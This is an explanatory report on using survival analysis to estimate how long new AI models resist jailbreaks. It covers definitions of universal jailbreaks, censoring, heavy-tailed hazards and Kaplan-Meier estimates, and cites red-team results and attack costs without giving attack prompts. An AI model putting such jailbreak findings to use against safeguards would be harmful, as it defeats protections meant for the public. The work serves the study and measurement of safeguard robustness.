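# How Long Until a New AI Model Is Jailbroken: Survival Analysis, Censoring and Heavy Tails

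## What is being timed, and the basic terms

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient relapsing, a machine part failing or a borrower defaulting. Since 2025, researchers have applied it to AI models, with a jailbreak as the event. A *jailbreak* is an input or procedure that gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as assistance with building a weapon. As safeguards, developers train the model to decline dangerous requests, and some also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block what looks harmful.

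Nobody has made the layers of safeguards unbreakable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a company post about one of its strongest models, says that full robustness is probably impossible for any AI model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the British government's testers found a way through the safeguards of every system they examined. Good safeguards delay misuse. The institute describes an "adaptation buffer", the time between when defenders see a dangerous capability coming and when malicious actors can use it cheaply, during which society can prepare.

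The time until someone finds a jailbreak for a new model follows a distribution that an average may describe badly. A model that has gone a month without a jailbreak may be jailbroken tomorrow or may last for years. The question is whether the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very long waits are common enough to matter, and how far the evidence can settle this.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

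Jailbreaks differ in breadth. Anthropic distinguishes minor ones, which reach only requests that the classifiers block as a precaution, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock some specific dangerous behaviour. A *universal jailbreak* works across a wide range of forbidden requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define it most fully in *Constitutional Classifiers*, as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably defeats the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed, specific harmful information. They had in mind a non-expert attempting a long technical process, who cannot check the answers, needs help at many different steps, and gains little from general knowledge.

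To time a universal jailbreak, researchers have to put numbers on "vast majority" and "detailed", and each team has chosen its own. Sharma and colleagues looked for a jailbreak that answered all ten of their questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used eight questions and also counted a lesser event, the "high-risk vulnerability", for attacks that answered more than five. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the test requests in any one of five domains. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* requires consistent success across a wide variety of harmful queries but gives no figure. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks that scores breadth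 separately from the capability an attacker gains, but the industry has no agreed standard, so two teams that each announce a first universal jailbreak may mean different things.

### Start, event and clock

A *time-to-jailbreak* is the time from a chosen start to the first jailbreak of a particular kind, measured on a particular clock. The number can't be interpreted unless the start, the kind of jailbreak and the clock are all stated.

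In an invented example, a company gives outside testers access to a new model on 1 March, releases it to the public on 1 April and patches its safeguards on 20 April. On 3 April a user extracts one forbidden answer. On 10 May another user, after 25 hours of work, finds a universal jailbreak.

| Start | Wait for one forbidden answer | Wait for a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First tester access, 1 March | 33 days | 70 days |
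| Public release, 1 April | 2 days | 39 days |
| Last patch, 20 April | 20 days at most | 20 days |

All of these figures are correct. Counting from tester access includes the whole search. Counting from release leaves out whatever the testers found and the company fixed beforehand, which may include the easiest discoveries. Counting from the patch treats the repaired system as a new one. The bottom row has "at most" because the universal jailbreak of 10 May also yields single answers, and somebody may have obtained one sooner.

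By the same reasoning, whenever one event includes another, the wait for the stricter event is never shorter. The gap can be large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker put the time to jailbreak one model at about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful categories. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) uses a lenient definition, counting a response as a jailbreak even when the model refuses the final goal, provided it gives the specific steps towards it. A strict definition would require the jailbreak to hold through long agentic work, in which the model carries out a chain of actions with tools. OpenAI designed the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 models around such chains, with barriers at successive steps, so one bad answer falls far short of a completed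 attack.

People already disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch in June 2026, but Anthropic denied that it was a real jailbreak. Three weeks after the launch, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. The time to jailbreak was therefore very short by the hacker's definition but, as far as Anthropic knew, at least three weeks by the stricter one.

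The wait can be measured in calendar time, hours of effort, money or number of attempts, and the chosen unit is called the *clock*. Calendar time is the easiest to read but the hardest to interpret, because it includes days when few people are searching. For most of those three weeks, for example, Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5 for all users because of a US export order. Effort is closer to what safeguards resist, but the total depends on whose effort is counted. In the invented case, it is 25 hours if only the successful user counts, and perhaps thousands if everyone who tried and failed is included. Effort can also include machine time. OpenAI reports that automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of running time on AI chips).

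When the clock counts money spent, the result depends on how efficiently the attacker searches as well as on the model. Timm and colleagues estimate that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons requests on xAI's Grok 4.5 costs $102 if the attacker screens candidates cheaply before testing them in full, and $719 without the screening.

Attempts are an ambiguous unit because studies define them differently. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) counts how many responses it takes for a given prompt to produce an unsafe one. Topol likewise repeats one prompt word for word. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents in multi-turn conversations, counts the distinct strategies tried.

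Measuring time in queries or in hours can also change which system looks stronger. When Cunningham and colleagues compared successive versions of their classifiers, testers found 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries against one version and 5 in 569,000 against another, or about 0.009 per thousand queries for each. Yet the average discovery took 33 hours against the second version and longer against the first, where the one universal jailbreak took 100 hours. These counts are too small to rank the systems, and the team changed the questions and rewards between tests, but the example shows that systems equally robust per query may differ in robustness per hour.

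The shape of the distribution can depend on whether time is measured in calendar days or in hours of attackers' work. Suppose each hour of work has the same chance of success, but attackers lose interest over the weeks. Fewer jailbreaks are then found each week even though the model hasn't changed, so the distribution can have a heavy tail in days but a light one in hours of work.

### Survival function, density and hazard

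Call the wait T. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that nobody has found a jailbreak by time t:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The survival function S(t) starts at 1 and never rises. The *density* f(t) is the rate at which it falls, f(t) = −dS(t)/dt. Judged from the start of the search, the chance of a discovery in a short interval of length d starting at t is roughly f(t) × d.

Someone who has already waited until t without a discovery needs a different quantity. The *hazard* h(t) is the rate of discovery at time t, given that nothing has turned up before t:

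h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

Adding up the hazard from 0 to t gives the accumulated hazard, H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du. Because f is minus the slope of S, the hazard is minus the slope of the logarithm of S. Summing both sides from zero, where S equals 1, gives the identity that ties the subject together:

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Suppose the hazard is a steady 0.07 per hour. After 10 hours, the cumulative hazard H is 0.7 and the survival probability S is exp(−0.7), or about 50%. After 20 hours, H is 1.4 and S is about 25%. H can exceed 1 without making discovery certain, because it is not a probability. If H levels off, S does too. For example, if H levels off at 2, about 14% of such models would never be jailbroken, however long the search.

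On an attempt clock, time moves in whole steps, and the hazard at each step is an ordinary probability. *Helpful to a Fault* uses this version, defining the hazard as the probability that strategy s breaks the agent, given that the agent has withstood the first s − 1 strategies. The probability of surviving several steps is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. When the hazards are small, this product is close to exp(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards, so the discrete and continuous versions approximately agree.

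### Searches that end without an answer

Many waits are only partly observed, and statisticians call such observations censored. The most common kind is *right-censoring*, where observation stops before a jailbreak appears. Right-censored data alone cannot show whether a jailbreak would take a very long time or never appear. If an analyst stops observing the invented model on 1 May, before anyone has found a universal jailbreak, the wait is recorded as "more than 30 days" from release. Topol's experiment stops after ten tries at each prompt, so any prompt still unbroken has a wait of more than ten tries. Timm and colleagues mark several combinations of model and domain ">$14.2k", meaning they are 95% confident that finding a universal jailbreak there, if one exists, would cost at least that much.

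*Left-censoring* occurs when the event happens before the first check. An observer who first checks on 5 April and finds an undated forbidden answer already circulating knows only that the wait was at most four days. Public records of jailbreaks are often left-censored, because a finder may keep quiet for weeks and the publication date is only the latest possible date of discovery. *Interval-censoring* occurs when the event happens between two checks. A researcher who checks weekly and sees no universal jailbreak on 6 May but sees one on 13 May knows that the wait was between 35 and 42 days.

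Topol calls a censored search "informative", meaning that if a model withstands every attempt, that is some evidence of its robustness. In statistics, however, *informative censoring* is a fault in the data. It occurs when the moment observation stops is related to how near a discovery was, and it biases standard estimates of the wait. A company introduces this fault if it halts a test because the testers are getting close, and then patches the model.

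### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

The simplest distribution of waits is the exponential, which has a constant hazard λ and S(t) = exp(−λt), and the other distributions are compared with it. This report uses *heavy tail* in the broad sense, to mean a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, however small its λ. Many writers use the phrase more narrowly, for a *power-law tail*, in which S(t) falls like t^(−α). The number α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. Far out in a power-law tail with α = 1, each doubling of the time halves the chance of survival.

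Power laws are one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in the broad sense of the term. The three distributions below all have a median of 10 hours, so half of all searches succeed by then. The second is a Weibull distribution and the third is a Lomax distribution.

| Survival function (t in hours) | Still unbroken at 100 hours | At 1,000 hours | At 10,000 hours | Median further wait after 100 quiet hours |
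|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: 2^(−t/10) | 0.1% | practically none | practically none | 10 hours |
| Heavy, not a power law: 2^(−√(t/10)) | 11% | 0.1% | 3 in 10 billion | 73 hours |
| Power law, α = 1: 10/(10 + t) | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 110 hours |

At 100 hours the two heavy tails are nearly indistinguishable, and the one that is not a power law is slightly higher. They diverge only later, and few searches run that long. Evidence that rules out the exponential may therefore not be enough to choose between the other two.

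A developer or regulator would care most about the last column. Under an exponential law with a known rate, a long quiet period doesn't change the chance of a discovery in the next hour, which is about 7% at the start and still about 7% after 100 hours without one. Someone unsure of the rate would still learn from the quiet period that the rate is probably low. Under the power law, the chance in the next hour drops to about 0.9% after the same 100 hours, and the typical remaining wait grows elevenfold.

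The mean wait equals the area under S(t). For a power law with α of 1 or less, that area is infinite, even though half the searches in the table end within 10 hours. In real data the mean is finite because every search eventually stops, but it depends on when people gave up. If every search in the power-law row stopped at 1,000 hours, the mean time spent would be 46 hours; with a limit of 10,000 hours, it would be 69. Means can be compared across models only if their cut-offs are reported. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which times a different kind of failure in AI agents, reports both the mean number of steps before the failure and the cut-off, which was step 20 for every run.

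## How the shape of the hazard decides the length of the tail

The frequency of very long waits depends on how quickly the hazard falls as a search goes on. Because S(t) = exp(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the tail depends on how fast H(t) grows. If H(t) grows in proportion to time, the tail is light. If it grows more slowly than that, the tail is heavy, and if it approaches a finite limit, some models are never jailbroken.

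### From hazard to tail

If the hazard is constant at r per hour, the cumulative hazard is H(t) = rt and survival follows the exponential distribution, S(t) = exp(−rt). (The letter r replaces the earlier λ because λ is a parameter of the Lomax distribution.) For a median of 10 hours, r is ln 2 / 10, or about 0.069 per hour.

In a *Weibull distribution* the hazard is proportional to a power of time, t^(k−1). With a scale of b hours,

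h(t) = (k/b)(t/b)^(k−1)

H(t) = (t/b)^k

S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1, as it does for parts that wear out, and falls when k is below 1. In the last case, physicists call the survival curve a stretched exponential. Its tail is heavy because rt eventually exceeds (t/b)^k for any positive r, so the curve falls more slowly than any exponential e^(-rt). Even so, the mean, the variance and every higher moment are finite. The average of T^n is b^n Γ(1 + n/k), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions (Γ(m + 1) = m! for whole m). With k = 0.5 and a median of 10 hours, b is 20.8 hours and the mean wait is 2b, about 42 hours.

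A power law needs a hazard that falls faster. Suppose that after some time t₀ the hazard equals α/t. Between t₀ and t it adds α ln(t/t₀) to the total, so

S(t) = S(t₀) × exp(−α ln(t/t₀)) = S(t₀) × (t/t₀)^(−α)

The hazard only has to approach α/t as t grows. *Toward a Hazard Rate Framework for Regular and Rapid Variation* (Li, 2025) gives the precise test, which goes back to the mathematician Richard von Mises: if t × h(t) tends to a positive number α, then S(xt)/S(t) tends to x^(−α) for every x > 0. This is because the ratio equals exp(−∫ u h(u) du/u), with u running from t to xt. When t is large, u h(u) is close to α, so the integral is close to α ln x. The converse also holds, provided the density eventually decreases. The test is slightly looser than requiring a pure power law, since S can include a slowly changing factor such as a logarithm.

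When S is plotted against t with both axes logarithmic, t × h(t) is the steepness of the curve. For a power law, the curve straightens out at steepness α. The steepness for a Weibull distribution is k(t/b)^k, which grows without limit, so the curve keeps bending downwards.

The *Lomax distribution* is the standard power law for waits that start at zero:

h(t) = α/(λ + t)

H(t) = α ln((λ + t)/λ)

S(t) = (λ/(λ + t))^α

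Here λ, measured in hours, sets how long the hazard stays near its starting value of α/λ before the 1/t decline takes over.

Some tails are heavier than any power law. Li's example is S(t) = 1/ln t, for t above 2.718, whose hazard is 1/(t ln t). Every search succeeds eventually, because the total hazard grows without limit. But the time must be squared for the survival probability to halve. If t is in hours, 10% of searches are still going at 22,000 hours and 5% at 485 million hours.

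If the hazard falls slightly faster, its total over all time is finite. For example, if h(t) = c/(1 + t)², then H(t) = ct/(1 + t), which approaches c as t grows. S levels off at exp(−c), so with c = 1 about 37% of models would never be jailbroken. A model still unbroken after 99 hours would have about a 1% chance of ever being jailbroken.

A hazard that decreases over time does not imply power-law waits, though people often infer them from it. If the hazard decreases to a positive floor, the tail is exponential and therefore not heavy. *Hazard Rates and Subexponential Distributions* (Baltrunas, Omey and Van Gulck, 2006) notes that if the hazard decreases to zero, the tail is heavy in the broad sense. Even then it need not be a power law, since a Weibull distribution with k = 0.5 has a hazard that goes to zero but a tail that eventually drops below every power of t.

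The length of the tail depends on how fast the hazard falls, and a power law requires a hazard that falls as 1/t. If the hazard is 0.5/t^p per hour, starting at the first hour, then p = 1 gives a power law with α = 0.5, and 1% of models survive to 10,000 hours. With p = 0.9, the result is a stretched exponential, and 0.05% survive that long. With p = 1.1, 4.9% survive that long and 0.7% survive forever. An analyst who estimates p as "about 1, give or take 0.1" can't tell which of these outcomes to expect.

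Lomax (1954), after whom the distribution is named, met this difficulty in an early study of four types of business in Poughkeepsie, New York, between 1844 and 1926. Among businesses still trading, the chance of failure declined with age, and Lomax found that both a hyperbolic function and an exponential one described the decline well. A hyperbolic hazard, α/(λ + t), leads to the power law above. An exponentially falling hazard, a × exp(−ct), adds up to only a/c over all time, so a share exp(−a/c) of businesses would never fail. Dubey (1971), in *On models for business failure data*, objected that the exponential function "fails to yield a valid distribution function", presumably for this reason, and modified it. Dubey also found two more flexible families that fitted the Poughkeepsie data better than either of Lomax's functions.

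### Three waits with the same median

The three curves with a median of 10 hours compared earlier are an exponential with r = 0.069, a Weibull with k = 0.5 and b = 20.8, and a Lomax with α = 1 and λ = 10. The steepness t × h(t) shows why the two heavy tails are close at 100 hours but far apart later.

| Hours without a discovery | Exponential | Weibull, k = 0.5 | Lomax, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
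| 10 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 6.9 | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 3.5 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 693 | 11 | 1.00 |

Around 100 hours, the Weibull and Lomax curves have nearly the same height and slope. They cross at about 180 hours, when only 5% of searches are still running. After that, the Lomax slope stays constant while the Weibull slope keeps getting steeper, so the curves separate increasingly fast.

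In absolute terms, those two curves differ most at the very beginning. After one hour, 80% of the Weibull searches are still going, compared with 91% of the Lomax ones, because the Weibull hazard is infinite at time zero. Most discoveries in a real dataset are early, so one family may fit the whole record better because it matches the first few hours. Its forecast for hour 10,000 then depends on the formula and hardly at all on the data.

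The difference also affects how long someone should expect to go on waiting. Statisticians call the expected further wait, after t hours without a discovery, the *mean residual life*. It is the area under the rest of the survival curve divided by its present height:

m(t) = (1/S(t)) × ∫ S(u) du, with u running from t to infinity

For the Lomax distribution with α above 1, the integral is λ^α (λ + t)^(1−α)/(α − 1). Dividing by S(t) leaves

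m(t) = (λ + t)/(α − 1)

So the expected further wait rises linearly with the time already spent. With α = 2 and a median of 10 hours, λ is 24.1, and the expected further wait is 24 hours at the start, 124 hours after 100 hours without a jailbreak and 1,024 hours after 1,000. The expected further wait always grows when the hazard falls, a standard result that *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) applies to a related distribution, but it can grow more slowly than this. For the Weibull curve above, it goes from 42 hours to 133 and then 330 at the same points, growing roughly as the square root of time. For the exponential, it stays at 14 hours.

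When α is 1 or less, the mean wait is infinite, and so is the expected further wait at every point, so the median is the better summary. After t hours without a jailbreak, the median further wait is (λ + t)(2^(1/α) − 1), which is finite for every positive α. If α is 0.5 and the initial median is 10 hours, the median further wait after 100 hours without a jailbreak is 310 hours.

### Falling hazards from steady ones

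The hazard in pooled data can fall over time even when no individual's hazard does. In the classic example, the failure rate of air-conditioning equipment seemed to decrease with time when records from a fleet of jets were pooled. Proschan examined the planes one by one in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in 2000). Each plane had a constant failure rate, but the rates differed from plane to plane, and pooling them produced the decline.

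The same sorting could happen among AI models. Imagine 100 new models under equally intense attack, of which 50 have a steady hazard of 0.2 per hour and 50 a steady hazard of 0.02. The pooled hazard starts at the average, 0.11. After 10 hours, about 7 of the weak models and 41 of the strong ones remain unbroken, and the pooled hazard is 0.046. After 20 hours, about 1 weak model and 34 strong ones remain, and the pooled hazard is 0.025. The pooled hazard falls towards the lower of the two rates because the weak models drop out, even though no individual model has become harder to break. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) describes the general case of two rates and applies it to the popularity of search-engine queries.

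The fall is inevitable whenever rates differ. If R is a model's own steady rate, the pooled hazard at time t is the average of R among the models that have survived to t. Differentiating that average gives

dh(t)/dt = −(variance of R among survivors at time t)

A variance can't be negative, so the pooled hazard never rises, and it is level only when all the survivors have the same rate.

With a convenient choice of rates, the mixture can be worked out exactly. Let R follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive quantities, with density

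g(r) = λ^α r^(α−1) exp(−λr)/Γ(α)

A model with rate r survives to t with probability exp(−rt). Averaging over the models,

S(t) = ∫ exp(−rt) g(r) dr

Putting in the density and joining the two exponentials gives

S(t) = (λ^α/Γ(α)) × ∫ r^(α−1) exp(−(λ + t)r) dr

The remaining integral is the one that defines the gamma function, with r rescaled by λ + t, and it equals Γ(α)/(λ + t)^α. The gamma functions cancel, leaving

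S(t) = (λ/(λ + t))^α

This is the Lomax distribution. Even if each model has a constant hazard, the pooled survival times have a power-law tail when the individual rates are unknown. Among models that have not been jailbroken by time t, the rates still follow a gamma distribution with the same α, but with λ + t in place of λ. Their average rate is therefore α/(λ + t), which is the pooled hazard.

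The same algebra applies to a single model whose rate is unknown. In that case g(r) describes the observer's uncertainty before the search, and each hour without a discovery adds one to λ. The prior is equivalent to having already watched λ hours of searching and seen α discoveries. With α = 1 and λ = 10, the estimated rate starts at 0.1 per hour and drops to 0.009 after 100 hours without a discovery.

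### The slowest rates control the tail

The gamma distribution was chosen because it makes the algebra easy, but most of its shape doesn't affect the tail. After t hours, nearly all models with rates far above 1/t have been jailbroken, while most with rates far below 1/t have not. So S(t) is roughly the share of models whose rate is below 1/t, and the shape of the tail depends on how that share shrinks as 1/t approaches zero.

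| Rates near zero | Tail of the pooled wait | Pooled hazard far out |
|---|---|---|
| The share below r shrinks like r^α (gamma; uniform from zero, with α = 1) | Power law with index α | α/t |
| Log-normal: the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve | Heavy; the log-log curve steepens slowly and never straightens | Falls a little more slowly than 1/t |
| Positive stable: exponentially few slow rates, and a long tail of fast ones | Weibull with k below 1 | Proportional to t^(k−1) |
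| No rate below some r₀ above zero | Eventually exponential, or slightly lighter | Falls to r₀ |
| A share p of models has a rate of exactly zero | Levels off at p | Falls to zero, with a finite total of ln(1/p) |

Abbring and van den Berg (2006), in *The Unobserved Heterogeneity Distribution in Duration Analysis*, give a reason beyond convenience for using the gamma distribution in the power-law row. They proved that if the share of rates below r behaves like a power of r near zero, the survivors' rates, multiplied by the time elapsed, approach a gamma distribution, however the other rates were distributed at the start. The match was close within about one typical wait in most of the cases they plotted, but it took far longer in a case they constructed with a logarithm in the distribution of rates.

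The condition covers any distribution of rates with a finite, positive density at zero, such as a uniform or exponential distribution, and all of these give α = 1. For example, if models' rates are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 per hour, 0.5% of the models survive 1,000 hours and 0.05% survive 10,000. The mean wait is then infinite, even though the rates themselves don't look extreme.

Predictions for the longest waits differ by orders of magnitude depending on whether we assume an exponential distribution for the rates or for their reciprocals, the typical waits. An exponential distribution of rates gives the pooled wait a power-law tail with α = 1, while an exponential distribution of typical waits gives it only a stretched-exponential tail with k = 0.5. *Spatial hierarchical modeling of threshold exceedances using rate mixtures* (2019) gives a general rule for Weibull-type tails, and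 the second result is a special case of it. The pooled index is the product of the two indices divided by their sum, so here it is (1 × 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

A log-normal distribution is a natural guess when many independent factors multiply to set a model's strength. With this distribution, the log-log curve looks straight over a limited range. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the rate is 2, about 12% of models have a rate below a tenth of the median, and 1.1% below a hundredth. The share shrinks by a factor of 12 between those two points, then by 39 and 134 over the next two tenfold steps towards zero. Under a power law, it would shrink by the same factor at each step. *Asymptotic tail behavior of phase-type scale mixture distributions* (Rojas-Nandayapa and Xie, 2015) places the log-normal mixture in a class called the Gumbel domain in extreme-value theory. On an unbounded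 range, tails in that class fall faster than any power, according to *Extremes and regular variation* (2020), so the curve must keep steepening.

The Weibull row comes from physics, where stretched exponentials describe how many materials relax after a disturbance. Johnston (2008), in *Stretched Exponential Relaxation Arising from a Continuous Sum of Exponential Decays*, worked out which mixture of steady rates produces one. For k = 0.5, with s the rate multiplied by b, the density is

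P(s) = exp(−1/(4s))/√(4πs³)

The exponential factor makes very low rates extremely rare. At high rates, the density falls so gradually that the average rate is infinite, so the Weibull hazard is infinite at time zero. Johnston points out that every real system must have an upper limit on its rates, so a real mixture can't follow the Weibull curve all the way back to time zero.

Johnston's density lets us compare the slow models behind the two heavy tails in the worked example. Rates are below 0.01 per hour for 12% of models in the Weibull mixture and 9.5% in the Lomax mixture. Rates are below 0.001 per hour for about one in a million models in the Weibull mixture and 1% in the Lomax mixture. The two populations are alike except for models so resistant that a typical search would take more than 1,000 hours.

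Rojas-Nandayapa and Xie show that a mixture of steady hazards has a heavy tail of any kind if and only if its rates come arbitrarily close to zero, so that the typical waits have no upper bound. A mixture of finitely many positive rates is therefore eventually light-tailed, but it can resemble a power law for as long as anyone is likely to watch. Okada, Yamanishi and Masuda (2019), in *Long-tailed distributions of inter-event times as mixtures of exponential distributions*, fitted such mixtures to the gaps between events in records of human behaviour, which researchers often describe with power laws. Using a criterion that penalises needless complexity, they selected mixtures with only a few components, and these fitted the data about as accurately as power laws fitted by leading methods.

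For jailbreaks, then, the length of the tail depends mainly on how many models have very low hazards, and short searches reveal little about that. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it examined, which is evidence against a large share of models being unbreakable. But this doesn't show whether the slowest rate is 0.01 per hour or a thousand times lower, and those two rates belong in different rows of the table when the records cover only a few hundred hours.

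### Telling sorting from a real fall

A hazard may also fall because the search gets harder. Testers try their most promising ideas first, so if those fail, the remaining ideas are less likely to work. Suppose every model is identical and its hazard declines as α/(λ + t). The survival function is then (λ/(λ + t))^α, the same one that sorting produces when models have constant hazards that vary according to a gamma distribution. With only one waiting time per model, the two explanations predict the same data, so observing more models cannot distinguish them.

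Sorting and exhaustion predict different results when a fresh team takes over. Suppose a model in the Lomax example, with a median of 10 hours, survives a 100-hour search, and a new team then starts from nothing. If sorting explains the curve, the model is probably one of the strong ones, and its chance of lasting another 10 hours is 110/120, or 92%. If the first team ran out of good ideas, the new team brings its own and the chance returns to 50%, so a developer who mistakes the first team's exhaustion for the model's strength will be far too confident.

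Statisticians call an unobserved difference in hazard between subjects a *frailty*. Economists had to consider frailty when they studied unemployment, where the chance of finding work falls the longer someone has been out of a job. Long unemployment may damage people's prospects, or the most employable people may find work first. Economists usually use the mixed proportional hazard model, which multiplies a time pattern common to everyone, a factor for observed characteristics and a frailty. Lancaster and Nickell argued in 1980 that nobody could separate the time pattern from the frailty. Elbers and Ridder (1982), in *True and Spurious Duration Dependence*, showed that the two can be separated if the model includes observed explanatory variables.

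A known difference between models can reveal sorting, because sorting erodes the effect of that difference. Suppose a safeguard halves each model's hazard, and researchers time jailbreaks with and without it. If all models are otherwise alike, the unprotected group has twice the hazard of the protected group throughout the search. If there is hidden variation, the unprotected group loses its weak members faster, so the survivors in the two groups grow more alike in hazard. With gamma-distributed rates, and α = 1 and λ = 10 for the protected group, the ratio of hazards falls from 2 at the start to 1.33 after 10 hours and 1.05 after 100.

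This test is reliable only if the safeguard multiplies the hazard by the same factor throughout. A safeguard that stops simple attacks but fails against sustained ones would also make the ratio shrink, even without sorting. The test also requires that the two groups of models not differ systematically in hidden ways, which is doubtful if developers put the strongest safeguards on their most capable models.

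Heckman and Singer (1984), in *The Identifiability of the Proportional Hazard Model*, found further conditions under which the separation works, including some that need no explanatory variables but require the hazard to follow a particular mathematical family. According to *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012), the separation in their setting rests entirely on strong assumptions of this kind when there is only one wait per subject, which explains why results change with the distribution the analyst picks. An analyst can find plenty of frailty in a Lomax-shaped record by assuming steady individual hazards, or a steep decline in the hazard by assuming identical models.

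Ridder and Verbakel, in *On the estimation of the proportional hazards model*, found that leaving frailty out altogether makes the estimated hazard rise less, or fall more, over time than the true one, and makes the estimated effects of observed characteristics too small. Sorting can also hide a hazard that rises for every individual. *Properties and Applications of some Distributions derived from Frullani's integral* (2014) describes mixtures in which each component has a rising Weibull hazard, but the pooled hazard rises, then falls, and rises again only in the extreme tail. A team could therefore be getting steadily better at attacking each model while the pooled rate of discovery falls.

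Repeated waits on the same subject can help distinguish differences in model strength from a slowing search, with less reliance on formulas. If models differ in strength, one that survives a long first search will tend to survive a long second search. If they are identical and only the search slows, the two waits will be unrelated. Alvarez, Borovičková and Shimer (2015) used pairs of waits from labour-market records and price changes. With two observations per subject, they could estimate the mixed proportional hazard model without choosing a family in advance. They also tested its three-part structure, which did not fit. For jailbreaks, the second search would have to start without knowledge of the first, which is hard to ensure when attackers share what they learn.

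## What can be estimated when many searches end without a jailbreak

The length of the tail depends on the models that resist longest, but testing often stops before anyone jailbreaks them. Suppose testers attack ten hypothetical models for up to 100 hours each. They jailbreak five, after 1, 2, 6, 7 and 30 hours. Two tests end early, at 4 and 20 hours, because the testers move to other work. The last three models are still unbroken at 100 hours.

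The five successes took 9.2 hours on average, but this is a poor estimate of the typical wait because it leaves out every model that was not jailbroken. Topol's results table seems to contain a similar mistake. It gives a median time-to-jailbreak of 2 tries for Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, although 90% of the prompts had not worked after ten tries. The 2 appears to be the median among only the prompts that worked.

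Two other shortcuts bias the survival estimate in opposite directions, as *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve* explains for patients who leave a medical study early. Counting the two interrupted tests as jailbreaks at the moment they stopped gives a 30-hour survival estimate of 3 in 10, which is too low. Counting both models as unbroken throughout gives 5 in 10, which is too high.

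### The Kaplan-Meier curve

Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, gave the standard solution, which uses each search for exactly as long as it lasted. At each discovery, the analyst counts the models still under test and works out what share of them got through. Multiplying these shares together gives the survival curve. If d of the n models still under test fall at a given time,

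S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all discovery times up to t

| Hours | Models still under test | Share that got through | Estimated S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 7 | 6/7 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.43 |

The curve drops only when a jailbreak is found. Interrupted tests reduce the number still under test, which makes later drops bigger. The median wait is 30 hours, the first time at which the curve is at or below one half. This is more than three times the average wait in the successful searches.

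A different calculation gives the same numbers and makes the method's main assumption easier to see. Each model starts with a weight of one tenth. When one model's test is interrupted at 4 hours, the calculation splits its weight equally among the seven models still under test, which raises each of their weights to 0.114. The discovery at 6 hours therefore lowers the curve by 0.114, from 0.80 to 0.69. In effect, the analyst assumes that the interrupted model would from then on have fared like the average of those seven.

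With ten models, the curve is very uncertain. The usual measure is Greenwood's formula, which Kaplan and Meier adapted from earlier work on mortality tables:

variance of S(t) ≈ S(t)² × sum of d/(n(n − d)) over the discoveries up to t

At 30 hours the sum is 1/90 + 1/72 + 1/42 + 1/30 + 1/12, or 0.165. The standard error is then 0.43 × √0.165 = 0.17, and the 95% interval runs from 9% to 77%. The formula can give impossible values, such as an upper limit of 109% after the first hour. Analysts avoid this by computing the interval for the logarithm of −ln S(t) and converting back, which gives 11% to 72% at 30 hours.

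The curve stops at 100 hours. When the longest observation is censored, Kaplan and Meier say only that survival beyond it lies between zero and the last value, here 0.43. They imagine a sample in which half die on the first day and the rest are alive after 1,000 days. They write that an analyst should report 50% survival at 1,000 days but should not infer that half would survive forever.

For the same reason, the mean wait can be estimated only up to a cut-off. The area under the survival curve up to 100 hours is 48.9, so a test that ends at the first jailbreak or at 100 hours, whichever comes first, would last about 49 hours on average.

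### Fitting a hazard to censored waits

To estimate survival at 1,000 hours, the analyst has to assume a formula for the hazard and choose the parameters that make the observations most probable. A jailbreak at time t contributes the density f(t) to that probability. A search that stopped at t without one contributes S(t), the chance of lasting at least that long. Because f(t) = h(t)S(t), the likelihood of the whole record is

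L = (product of S(t) over all searches) × (product of h(t) over the discoveries)

The likelihood can also include other incomplete records. A jailbreak that happened between checks at times a and b is interval-censored and contributes S(a) − S(b). One that happened before a first check at time a is left-censored and contributes 1 − S(a).

For a constant hazard r, the logarithm of L is 5 ln r − 370r, since the ten tests lasted 370 hours in total. This is largest when r = 5/370, or about 0.0135 per hour. The estimated rate is therefore the number of discoveries divided by all the hours searched, including hours from searches that found no jailbreak.

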